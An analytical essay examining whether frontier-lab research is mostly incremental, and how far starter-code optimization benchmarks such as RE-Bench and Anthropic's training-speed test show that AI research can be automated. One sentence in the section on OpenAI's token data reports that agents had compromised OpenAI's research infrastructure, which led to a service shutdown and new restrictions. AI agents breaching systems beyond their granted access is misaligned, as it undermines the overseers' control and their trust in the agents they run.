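# Whether frontier lab research work is mostly incremental improvement of existing code

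## The claim, and the tests it is used to interpret

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2025 they have handed a growing part of their own engineering and research to agents, which are AI models that run code, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents do particularly well on tests that supply working code and ask for a faster or better version of it. Some people at the labs take those results as a sign that much of AI research can be automated. That conclusion depends on the premise that most research work at a frontier lab is incremental, meaning that staff change an existing system within a known approach and rarely introduce a new approach.

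### How labs build a model

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. During pre-training, the long first stage, developers train a new network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens. The training loss measures how far off those predictions are. An optimizer, a mathematical rule for turning errors into corrections, repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the loss falls. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, the model gains most of its knowledge and its general command of language at this stage. The training text for that family ranged from web pages and code to scientific literature.

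Post-training comes later and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. *K2-Horizon* used it especially to strengthen the models on long tasks that they carry out as agents, and varied the training recipe (the settings, data mixture, optimizer and schedule of a training run) between smaller and larger models more at this stage than at any other. One model may need several recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open model, divides both base training and post-training into sub-stages, each with its own data and method. Throughout this process, developers test intermediate versions to see whether a change helped and whether it damaged something that used to work, and use the results to plan later data and training.

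AI models depend on a great deal of software that users never see. Infrastructure code spreads a training run over thousands of chips and restarts it when one fails. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor or other AI chip. Since a training run repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times, a faster kernel can make the whole run cheaper. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) calls kernel optimization core to AI development because it determines how much useful work a lab gets out of its chips, both in training a model and in running it.

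The division into stages is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) considers sorting lab work by stage but rejects the idea, partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments occur in several stages.

### Starter-code optimization tasks

A starter-code optimization task gives an agent working code and a numerical score to improve by changing that code. Suppose a script trains a small language model in 100 seconds, and the task includes a timer and a correctness check that fails any version whose trained model has a loss above a fixed limit. The agent sees that the chip sits idle while the next batch of text loads from disk. It rewrites the loading step, and the run now takes 80 seconds and passes the check. Next it halves the number of training steps, which cuts the time to 40 seconds but leaves the loss too high, so it drops the change. A faster kernel for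 the slowest operation then cuts the run from 80 seconds to 50. The score is the original time divided by the final time, 100/50, or a twofold speedup. The task sets both the goal and the measure of progress, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether training time is the right thing to work on or how to compare two versions.

Researchers use the same set-up outside tests. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent work for two days on a 630-line program that trains a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied them to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. The agent had one file to edit, one metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy expects every frontier lab to work this way. He conceded that the job is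 far more complex at scale, where the training code is orders of magnitude bigger, but called solving it "just engineering". His result supports only the narrower claim that improvements found on one small model can carry over to another that is still fairly small.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were much weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. That is a real difference, but AutoML also raised high expectations. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert recalls immense hype around AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his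 job.

### The claim as the labs state it

The strongest published version of the claim is in a few sentences of *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that appeared on June 4, 2026. They mention two ideas that changed the field, the Transformer (the network design that all current frontier models use) and mixture-of-experts models (which activate only some of their parameters for any given token). They write that ideas of that size "arrive years apart" and that in the meantime "most progress is incremental": a lab enlarges part of a system, finds out what fails, repairs it and starts over. Favaro and Clark add that Anthropic's model, Claude, now excels at this kind of work, and they conclude that much of what advances the frontier can be automated.

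A month earlier, Clark had made the argument at greater length in his newsletter. He describes a loop in which people take a system that performs well, scale up some aspect of it (such as the data or computing power), find out what breaks, engineer a fix and scale it up again. He says a lot of other research consists of running variations of existing experiments with different parameters. He doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He concedes that progress would be slower without new insights. He also concedes that, while he believes AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, it is unclear how much of AI *research* it can automate.

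OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive process of integrating a new improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. This account partly supports the claim because it places much of the labour in testing and integration, where staff mostly work with existing systems. But OpenAI doesn't specify how new the improvement is, and a small change of settings would have to go through the same steps as a new network design.

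Anthropic supports the word "most" with the judgement of insiders rather than a tally of past advances. These insiders have seen far more of this work than any outsider, but they also work for a company that sells the models in question.

Anthropic raises an objection to its own argument. Humans still choose which problems to work on, and that choice may matter most. If Claude could not make it well, it would be a capable assistant that could not drive AI progress on its own. The company says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce such judgement. It replies with the passage on incremental progress, and adds that AI would speed up research even if Claude never acquired research taste, meaning skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust. People would concentrate on the small share of work that sets direction,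 and each would steer far more work than before. Models may also learn taste eventually, as they did with explaining jokes.

The reply that appeals to incremental progress seems to me to miss part of the objection, because choosing a problem is different from having a rare idea.

A team that only enlarges and repairs an existing system still has to choose what to enlarge, which failure to investigate and when to give up on a fix. Clark notes that intuition helps researchers choose the most fruitful parameters to vary, although he thinks AI can take over that choice too. So a lab whose work was entirely incremental could still depend on human judgement every day. The point about people steering more work does not have this gap, but it supports the more modest conclusion that research gets faster under human direction.

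### From a test score to faster progress

Getting from high scores on starter-code tasks to a forecast of rapid progress takes five steps:

1. Most of the work at a frontier lab is incremental.
2. Starter-code optimization tasks resemble that work.
3. Agents that succeed on the tasks will also succeed on a lab's own code.
4. Incremental work drives most progress in AI.
5. Automating incremental work will therefore speed up progress greatly.

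Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. Lab work may be more varied than the claim implies. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Alternatively, the work may be incremental but still very different from the tests. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model (training an existing model a little further) with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success. It warns against extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure.

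Success on a test that resembles lab work may still not carry over to that work. Anthropic cautions that the speedup on its training-speed test depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and should not be read as a real-world training speedup. A lab's production code may leave much less room, because experts have worked on it for years. According to Interconnects, agents do well at optimizing a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He gives no data for that figure, but if it is even roughly right, an agent could make most of the measurable gain and leave most of the difficult work undone.

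Time spent is also a poor guide to progress. Staff could spend nine tenths of their hours on small improvements while most of the progress came from the remaining tenth. And even if incremental work did drive progress, once it took almost no effort, the pace would depend on whatever else research requires. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

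Small doubts add up over a chain of five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8^5). Progress could still speed up greatly by another route, for instance if agents learned to choose problems well, but scores on starter-code tasks would then be weak evidence of that speedup.

### Existing code, new ideas and given scores

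Arguments about incremental work often mix three questions: whether the code already exists, whether the idea is new, and whether the assignment comes with a score. The answers can vary independently. A new rule for the size of an optimizer's corrections might take ten lines in a years-old training script, and would look like a minor edit to anyone judging by the amount of code changed. A lab that moves to a new type of chip may have to write thousands of lines of new kernels, even though they perform only familiar operations.

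Anthropic gives examples that differ in what people supplied at the start. In the training-speed test, Claude receives both the code and the score. In a safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but agents had to propose the hypotheses and design the experiments. In another case, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster and a small amount of text. The code existed and the repair needed no new idea, but Claude had no score to raise step by step. It had to find the cause, which was a single obscure debugging setting.

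This distinction exposes a gap between the first two steps of the inference. Work is incremental when the system already exists and the approach is known, whereas a starter-code task supplies existing code and a score and leaves the agent free to use a known method or invent a new one. Showing that most lab work resembles the tests would therefore require showing not only that most of it is incremental, but also that most incremental work comes with a usable score. Karpathy attached a similar condition to his prediction. In Kahn's report, he says that agents can take on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient stand-in, such as the results of training a smaller network.

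More senior researchers at a lab have more say in setting the goal. At Anthropic, new employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. These differences don't depend on how old the code is. A senior researcher who decides to spend the next quarter on the data mixture of an existing training recipe is doing incremental work, and she has to decide for herself what would count as an improvement.

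## What researchers at frontier labs spend their time on

A log of how staff spend their hours would be the obvious way to measure how much lab work is incremental, but the public evidence doesn't include one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for labs to adopt, describes software that would record how much of a researcher's day goes to activities such as reading papers, prompting coding assistants and reviewing their output. Someone would still have to write that software and address the privacy concerns. For now, outsiders have to rely on interviews, job advertisements, a list of research tasks and one lab's breakdown of what its staff delegate to agents.

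### Planning is quick, engineering is slow

The most detailed account of researchers' working day is *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), written before agents could do much of the work. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI based it on hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Only three worked at a large industry lab or had recently left one. Two others worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a doctorate.

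They described research as a loop in which a researcher settles on a hypothesis, writes the code for an experiment, runs it and analyses the result, which often leads to another hypothesis. If the code produces an unexpected number, the researcher has to start a smaller loop within this one, guessing at a cause and designing a small experiment to test the guess.

Owen separates high-level planning (choosing a research direction) from detailed planning (turning it into specific experiments). He also distinguishes three kinds of engineering. Prototype engineering produces the first working version of something, performance engineering improves an existing version, and debugging finds and fixes faults. Two interviewees described the added burden of scheduling jobs on a computing cluster and keeping them running, and one of them maintained a big spreadsheet to do it. People who worked on small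 experiments barely mentioned this work.

Six of the eight researchers stressed how much planning matters, and one pointed out that a poor choice of topic affects the whole project. Yet their descriptions suggest that planning takes little dedicated time. Owen doesn't estimate how much, because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments. All eight said engineering and debugging can be time-consuming. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails.

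Senior researchers do more management, but Owen's two accounts of the interviews differ on how much engineering they still do. According to the full report, senior interviewees spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others. In the shorter version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), engineering remains central to everyone's work even as they take on more planning and management. Both accounts are consistent with one interviewee's remark that people in AI who don't do engineering are almost always managing people who do.

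All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on engineering, partly because engineering takes so long that even partial help would save a lot of time. Engineering is also easier to check. A programmer can usually tell whether a bug is fixed, but interpreting a surprising result means reasoning about a situation nobody has met before, and a mistake can send the project in the wrong direction. The interviewees disagreed mainly about timing. Two expected agents to implement whole experiments from a written description within five years, while two others expected only modest help with routine code. The optimists have turned out to be closer to the truth. In September 2026, OpenAI described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

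Two of Owen's interviewees said that researchers learn about a problem by implementing it, and that they may need to know the details of the code to understand its results. If so, an agent that takes over the coding doesn't free all the hours the coding used to take, because the researcher must spend some of them studying what the agent did.

### Waiting for experiments

Part of a project's duration is the running time of its experiments rather than labour. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each staff member replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most said the running time of experiments would be the main thing still holding back progress. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

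The same interviewees said that labs routinely try ideas on small models first, and that the time needed to write the code usually limits how many they can try. Engineering may therefore take up most of the time in a small experiment, while most of the time in a large one goes to waiting for the chips. The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks and spoke to them in March 2024. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

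One of the five also said that more labour could still improve models through lower-precision arithmetic during training and tweaks to architecture, data curation, optimizers and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before a run). Nearly all of these are incremental in the sense used here. Another believed that the next three to ten years would probably bring a paradigm shift comparable to the discovery of the Transformer, which would encourage more exploratory work. Neither estimated how much time their colleagues spent on each kind of work.

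### Engineering can serve a new idea or an old one

Owen's interviews do not show whether lab work is mostly incremental, because Owen classifies work by activity rather than novelty. One interviewee spent most of a month implementing variants of sparse attention (network designs in which each token draws on only some of the other tokens in the text) that other people had already published, which was incremental work. Another described starting a new project with a literature review to make sure the idea was new, then building a simple baseline and gradually adding complexity. Most of that project would also have been coding, so the two projects would look alike in a log of hours spent on each activity.

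It is also hard to tell from job titles how researchers spend their time. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) compared public job descriptions and hiring accounts from AI labs and large technology companies and found that the duties of research scientists and research engineers overlap heavily. Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same title and tells applicants that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". OpenAI advertises for research engineers who can both improve large distributed systems and build the science behind the algorithms. One newly hired research scientist at Meta described a job closer to that of a mid-level software engineer.

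Research scientists and research engineers still differ in some ways. In Piskala's comparison of the roles, scientists' primary duties include proposing new algorithms and designing experiments, and they need only basic skill in optimizing code. Engineers optimize code extensively, but they often propose algorithms too.

Job advertisements describe the staff a company would like to have, and Piskala concedes that they can be aspirational. Some of his examples are a poor guide to frontier work in 2026. The Google DeepMind posting is for a team that applies AI to sustainability, and the Anthropic text dates from 2023. His curve shows hiring at frontier labs leaning towards research, but he labels it illustrative, so it can't serve as a measurement.

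An example that Piskala takes from the research engineer Akihiro Matsukawa shows why the boundary is hard to draw even for a single task. Suppose a lab wants to speed up a training run spread over many chips. Each chip works out its own corrections to the model, and the chips must regularly combine them, which takes time. An engineer can write a better communication routine, or she can change the training method so that the chips combine their corrections less often and add a mathematical adjustment for the difference. Both solutions start from the same code and have the same goal, but only the second changes how the model learns. Matsukawa thinks the ability to weigh such options makes a research engineer valuable.

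*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 said the difficulty was validation, because an AI model can produce plenty of ideas but also has to tell the good ones from the bad.

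Field and colleagues also found that staff at frontier labs mostly saw a path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected it to require conceptual breakthroughs. One professor who saw a clear path described the job as an enormous search through the settings for training and using models. A PhD student objected that nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea before it succeeds.

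The frontier staff's answer concerns what would have to happen before AI can do research. The interviewers didn't ask how people divided their time, so the answer isn't evidence about their daily work. The sample also has problems, because the team invited 182 people, chosen partly for their publications about self-improving AI, and most did not take part. Claude sorted the transcripts into the positions that the study compares.

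### Which tasks come with code and a score

Performance engineering is the closest of Owen's categories to a starter-code optimization task. He defines it as re-engineering an existing implementation to improve a fairly well-defined and measurable property, such as speed, usually in a mature codebase. One interviewee described writing a first version, making sure it is correct, timing it, finding what is slow and revising it. An agent that speeds up a training script follows much the same steps.

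Owen does not estimate how much time performance engineering takes. He rated its prospects for automation as unclear, while prototype engineering, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easiest to automate. One interviewee singled out the case in which nothing is broken and a researcher must choose what to change to improve a metric. Owen classed this as harder to automate, but agents have since become good at small versions of it, so his 2024 ranking is partly out of date.

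In June 2026, Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI published a newer and more detailed breakdown of the work. They modelled it on O*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O*NET's own entry for computer research scientists was too vague, with tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, so they drew up their own list from published literature and brainstorming. They split a task when parts of it seemed likely to be automated at very different times. They also divided work that calls for research taste more finely than the rest, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that taste.

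The table below compares Epoch AI's six categories with the definition of a starter-code task. The first two columns follow Epoch AI's scheme, and the third is an interpretation.

| Category | What it covers | Does it supply working code and a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | No. The result is a choice between projects |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Rarely. The code often doesn't exist yet |
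| Build | Code and datasets | Sometimes. Speeding up an existing program fits well, while a new dataset has no score until someone chooses a way to test it |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Sometimes. Speed and chip use are measurable, but much of the work is keeping systems healthy |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Rarely. The result is an interpretation |
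| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | No |

The "Run" category shows how work on an existing system can differ from the tests. It includes monitoring training runs and correcting problems as they emerge, as well as maintaining large clusters and recovering them quickly after a failure. This is hardly ever new research, so if it fits either category, it is incremental. But it often involves searching for the cause of a problem, as with the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, with no score to raise along the way. Cluster utilization is an exception, since an agent could try one scheduling rule after another and keep whichever leaves the fewest chips idle.

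Work on datasets is also a mixed case. If a lab already has a trusted benchmark, an agent can adjust the proportions of code, web text and scientific papers in the training data, train a small model on each version and keep the mix that scores best. One of Owen's interviewees described this kind of tweaking and observed that none of the sample tests Owen showed covered it, although it takes a lot of researchers' effort. Building a dataset for a skill that no benchmark measures is harder, because the researcher has to decide what the skill consists of before she can tell whether the data helped.

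Designing evaluations also involves more than raising a score, because the researcher has to create the score. Someone writing a test of whether a model deceives its users has to work out which score would be a meaningful measure of deception.

Researchers start from scores when they decide what to scale up. Suppose five changes to a post-training recipe each improved a small model, but there is only enough computing power to try one on a large model. The small-scale results are useful evidence, but they aren't enough to decide which change to try, because some techniques fail on small models and work on large ones, as one of Forethought's interviewees explained. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4.

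So starter-code tasks cover part of building, part of running, and not much else on the list. They could still take up much of the working week, because the list gives each task one line whether it takes ten minutes or a month.

Epoch AI's automation ratings have the same limitation. Its staff rated every task from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing. A 3 means AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. A 5 means AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Even if every rating were right, their average would not give the share of lab work that AI can do, because it would ignore how long each task takes. The list also describes research as people do it. AI systems might not need to write memos for one another, for example, or might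 make progress in ways unlike any human workflow.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six categories to classify the tokens that its research organization's coding agents used between January and August 2026. This is the closest thing to a direct record of work at a frontier lab because it comes from logs instead of the recollections used in the interview studies.

In January, the agents' output was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI gives no percentages for these changes.

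The early dominance of code fits what Owen's interviewees had predicted. The later growth in troubleshooting and monitoring is more informative about the claim, because these tasks mostly concern existing systems but usually have no score to improve. OpenAI's staff evidently find agents useful for incremental work well beyond the kind in starter-code tasks.

There are signs that people are doing less of the troubleshooting themselves. OpenAI found that daily new posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve other systems.

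People are asking each other for help less often, which is better evidence of a change in human work than a token count. OpenAI links the decline to agents' skill at troubleshooting its infrastructure, but more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, and the data don't separate the two explanations. The data also don't show how many hours people spent answering the old questions.

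The overall mix of work in the token data probably reflects the heaviest users more than a typical researcher. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here also means everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, which may make infrastructure work look more common than it is among scientists alone.

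Some of the troubleshooting in the last weeks of the data may have come from an unusual disruption. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and teams then had to rearrange their workflows under new restrictions.

### Shares of hours, tokens and progress

A share of tokens can differ greatly from a share of hours. A research lead might think for a week about whether to cancel a project and then announce the decision in one sentence. An agent might produce a hundred thousand tokens while renaming functions in an old program. Planning would therefore make up a small fraction of all tokens even if agents did a good deal of it, so a small fraction doesn't by itself show that they do little planning. Agents at OpenAI apparently do little, since the company says that people still set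 research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Shares of code, including Anthropic's figures for how much of its merged code Claude writes, can also differ greatly from shares of hours.

Agents' token use also reflects the work people have handed over, and handing it over changes the mix of work people still do. Suppose a team works 400 hours a week, with 240 spent on engineering, 40 on planning and 120 on everything else. If agents take over 200 of the engineering hours and nothing else changes, the team has 200 hours of work left, and engineering falls from 60% of the total to 20%. Planning's share doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the team still spends 40 hours on it.

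When AI saves a research team time, its members will spend some of the free hours instructing agents and checking their work, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would treat a shift of that kind as strong evidence of automation. They will also take on tasks that used to take too much time. A researcher might now build an interactive dashboard for her data, for instance, because AI makes it quick. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it therefore asked how much more value they created with AI. A question about speed can give a different answer when AI changes which tasks people do. For the same reason, an interview from 2024 is a poor guide to how a researcher divides her week in late 2026.

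Whether most research work is incremental also depends on what counts as work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If agents' running time counts as work, agents supplied about three quarters of it (3.1 out of 4.1). Most of the work at a lab could then be incremental even if most of what people do is not, because agents run for so many hours on small improvements. An agent-workday may achieve less than a human one, however, because agents can waste time while running.

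Measuring the work by computing power gives another breakdown. In a separate comparison of OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small part of each company's spending on computing power for research and development. It explains that frontier companies have many plausible research directions and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work. A researcher can set up such an experiment in an hour and occupy thousands of chips for a week, so the activities that use the most computing power may not take the most labour.

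Progress is harder to apportion than any of these. Suppose a lab spends equal effort on twenty changes to its training recipe, of which nineteen each cut the cost of training by 1% and one cuts it by 30%. Matching the large cut would take about 35 successive cuts of 1%, so the nineteen small changes took 95% of the effort but account for only about 35% of the total gain (19 of roughly 54 such cuts). With different numbers, the small changes could account for most of the gain. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, which would mean a few are worth far more than the rest.

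The gains often can't be separated, though even this calculation assumes they can. OpenAI writes that capabilities advance when all the steps of research go right together, and that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. If a new optimizer works only after an engineer fixes a fault in the data loader, there is no correct way to divide the gain between the optimizer and the fix.

None of these sources gives a usable percentage for incremental work. The closest figure comes from one of Owen's interviewees, who said that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. This interviewee had spent a month on variants of sparse attention, so Owen's sample task matched their work unusually well. Another interviewee thought the same agent would save hours or days in a project of several months. The 70% estimate for debugging is a share of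 coding time, and it includes debugging new ideas as well as old ones.

The interviews do support the weaker claim that researchers spent much more time on engineering than on planning before agents became capable. Most of this engineering was plausibly work on known approaches, given how much debugging, monitoring and tuning the interviewees described. To measure the share, a lab would have to record the hours each project took and whether its approach was already known when it began. The time-tracking software in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would sort hours by activity, such as reading or reviewing code, but would not record whether each project's approach was new.

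## What a starter-code task keeps of the job and what it removes

High scores on starter-code optimization tasks are evidence about lab work only if the tasks resemble that work. METR's RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) is useful for checking this because METR tested both human experts and agents on it. Anthropic uses a simpler test, in which each new Claude model speeds up the same small training program. Both tests keep the cycle of editing code, running it and measuring the result, which is a large part of an engineer's day. They also leave out parts of the job that matter little in some lab roles and a great deal in others.

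### The seven environments of RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 with seven environments, each with its own files, instructions and scoring. METR's Neev Parikh discussed them a month later in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Environment | What the agent or person has to do | Nearest lab job |
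|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Make a simple, slow function run fast on a graphics processor | Kernel tuning |
| Fine-tuning script | Cut the running time of a script that converts and fine-tunes a model, without changing its behaviour | Performance engineering on training code |
| Scaling laws | Train small models to predict the best settings, and the resulting loss, for a much larger one | Planning a large training run |
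| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Designing a network |
| Corrupted embedding | Repair a damaged model with the help of a smaller, intact one | Debugging a model |
| GPT-2 fine-tuning | Use reinforcement learning to make a small, old model better at answering questions | Post-training |
| Scaffolding | Write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Getting more out of an existing model |

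The kernel and the fine-tuning script fit the definition of a starter-code task exactly, while the others fit it less well. In the scaling-law environment, participants can't raise their score by testing answers, because the rules forbid training a model of the target size. Parikh considers this environment the most realistic of the three that involve loss, since frontier labs make the same kind of prediction all the time.

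He concedes that the restricted architecture and the corrupted embedding are contrived. No lab would have to do without division. METR chose the restriction because it rules out the usual techniques and forces people and agents to find substitutes. The embedding problem is closer to a puzzle. An embedding layer is a table in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each token. METR had shuffled the table so that, for example, "dog" had the numbers of some other word. Participants knew only that the layer was faulty, but anyone who worked out that the table had been shuffled could put the entries back.

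RE-Bench therefore tests more than small edits to working code. To do well in all seven environments, a model must also draw conclusions about a large experiment from small ones and work around an unfamiliar obstacle.

### From 0 to 1

Every environment comes with a starting solution that works. The person who designed the task also wrote a reference solution, typically by reading up on the best techniques and then working on the problem for several days. METR converts each result into a normalized score, on which the starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1:

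score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting code in the scaffolding environment solves 5% of the contest problems and the reference solution solves 25%. An attempt that solves 15% scores (15 − 5)/(25 − 5), or 0.5. An attempt that solves 30% scores 1.25, because the scale continues past the reference. The formula also works for measures such as loss, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative.

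Going from 0.5 to 1 on this scale usually takes more skill than going from 0 to 0.5, because METR designed the tasks with some improvements that are easy to find. It wanted even weak agents to score above zero fairly soon, so that the results would show differences between them.

### Experts and agents in 2024

For the human comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24% (about 17 attempts). The tasks were thus hard but feasible, and the reference solutions were some way from the best possible result, since experts could match or beat them in eight hours.

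METR recruited the experts from its professional network, strong PhD programmes and applicants who had passed several rounds of its hiring process. It matched them to environments that suited their backgrounds. They could use the internet and language models, so the human scores reflect any help they got from the chatbots available in 2024.

In METR's paper on the benchmark, whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

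Parikh's account of how each side worked helps explain the reversal. The experts achieved little in the first two hours, which they mostly spent understanding the problem and looking up common approaches. The agents wrote a solution within minutes and often had some improvement after 15 minutes. But they tended to get stuck repeating variations on their first idea, while the experts kept improving.

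METR calculated the 32-hour human score from different people's eight-hour attempts at the same environment. It drew four attempts at random, kept the best score, repeated this many times and averaged the results. It did the same for the agents, except that their runs could be shorter, so a 32-hour agent score could also be based on the best of 64 half-hour runs.

This method, called best-of-k, is a fair way to compare what can be achieved in a given amount of time, but it can't show what one expert or one agent would achieve in four days on the same problem. In a lab project, an engineer can use on Thursday what she learned from a failed experiment on Monday. No attempt in the RE-Bench data lasted long enough for that, so even the 32-hour comparison is about short projects.

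### Near the ceiling in 2026

The 2024 results are out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects pass-or-fail results from run logs published by METR. o1-preview, one of the leading models when the benchmark appeared, passed about 1% of the time, and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9%. GPT-5 passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%.

The rise has been uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex, the newest OpenAI model in the data, passed only 25%, fewer than the older GPT-5. Still, the best model has almost no room left to improve on the pass-or-fail version. Pass-or-fail scoring also loses information, because an attempt that barely passes counts the same as one far above the pass mark. METR has encountered this problem more widely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities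 that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

With every new model release, Anthropic runs a test with one task. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped up the starting code by about 3x on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x, and concludes that Claude went from very helpful to superhuman in this part of research in under a year.

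These multiples are useful for comparing models that started from the same code, and Anthropic recommends them for that purpose. A multiple means much less on its own, because it depends on how slow the starting code was. Suppose the original program contained a needless delay that doubled its running time, and everyone who took the test removed it. If Anthropic had fixed the delay beforehand, every score would have been half as large, with Claude Opus 4 at 1.5x, the human at 2x and Mythos Preview at 26x, but the ratios between the scores would have been the same.

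The multiple is also a poor measure of how much time a user would save. A 3x speedup removes 67% of the original running time, and a 52x speedup removes 98%. If an experiment consists of an hour of training and an hour of other work that Claude doesn't change, the 3x speedup cuts the total from 120 minutes to 80, and the 52x speedup cuts it to about 61. The training code runs about 17 times as fast with the 52x speedup as with the 3x speedup, but the whole experiment runs only about 1.3 times as fast.

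The comparison with a human also doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good at the job, although 52 is 13 times 4. Improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and Anthropic's calibration stops at 4x, so it doesn't show whether the same researcher would reach 52x in a week or never. RE-Bench is better in this respect because its reference solution shows what an expert achieved with several days' work. Its human results also come from 71 timed attempts, while Anthropic gives a single range and doesn't report the number of attempts.

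None of this undermines the main finding. The models' results rose from slightly below the human mark to far above it, while the task and the checks stayed the same. For optimizing a small program against a fixed check, only a very odd flaw in the test could explain a rise that large.

### Scope, goals and feedback

METR acknowledges in its paper that the RE-Bench environments are smaller in scope than real research engineering, have clearer goals and give feedback sooner. All three differences also apply to Anthropic's test. These differences probably make agents look better than they would in a lab, but how much better depends on the job.

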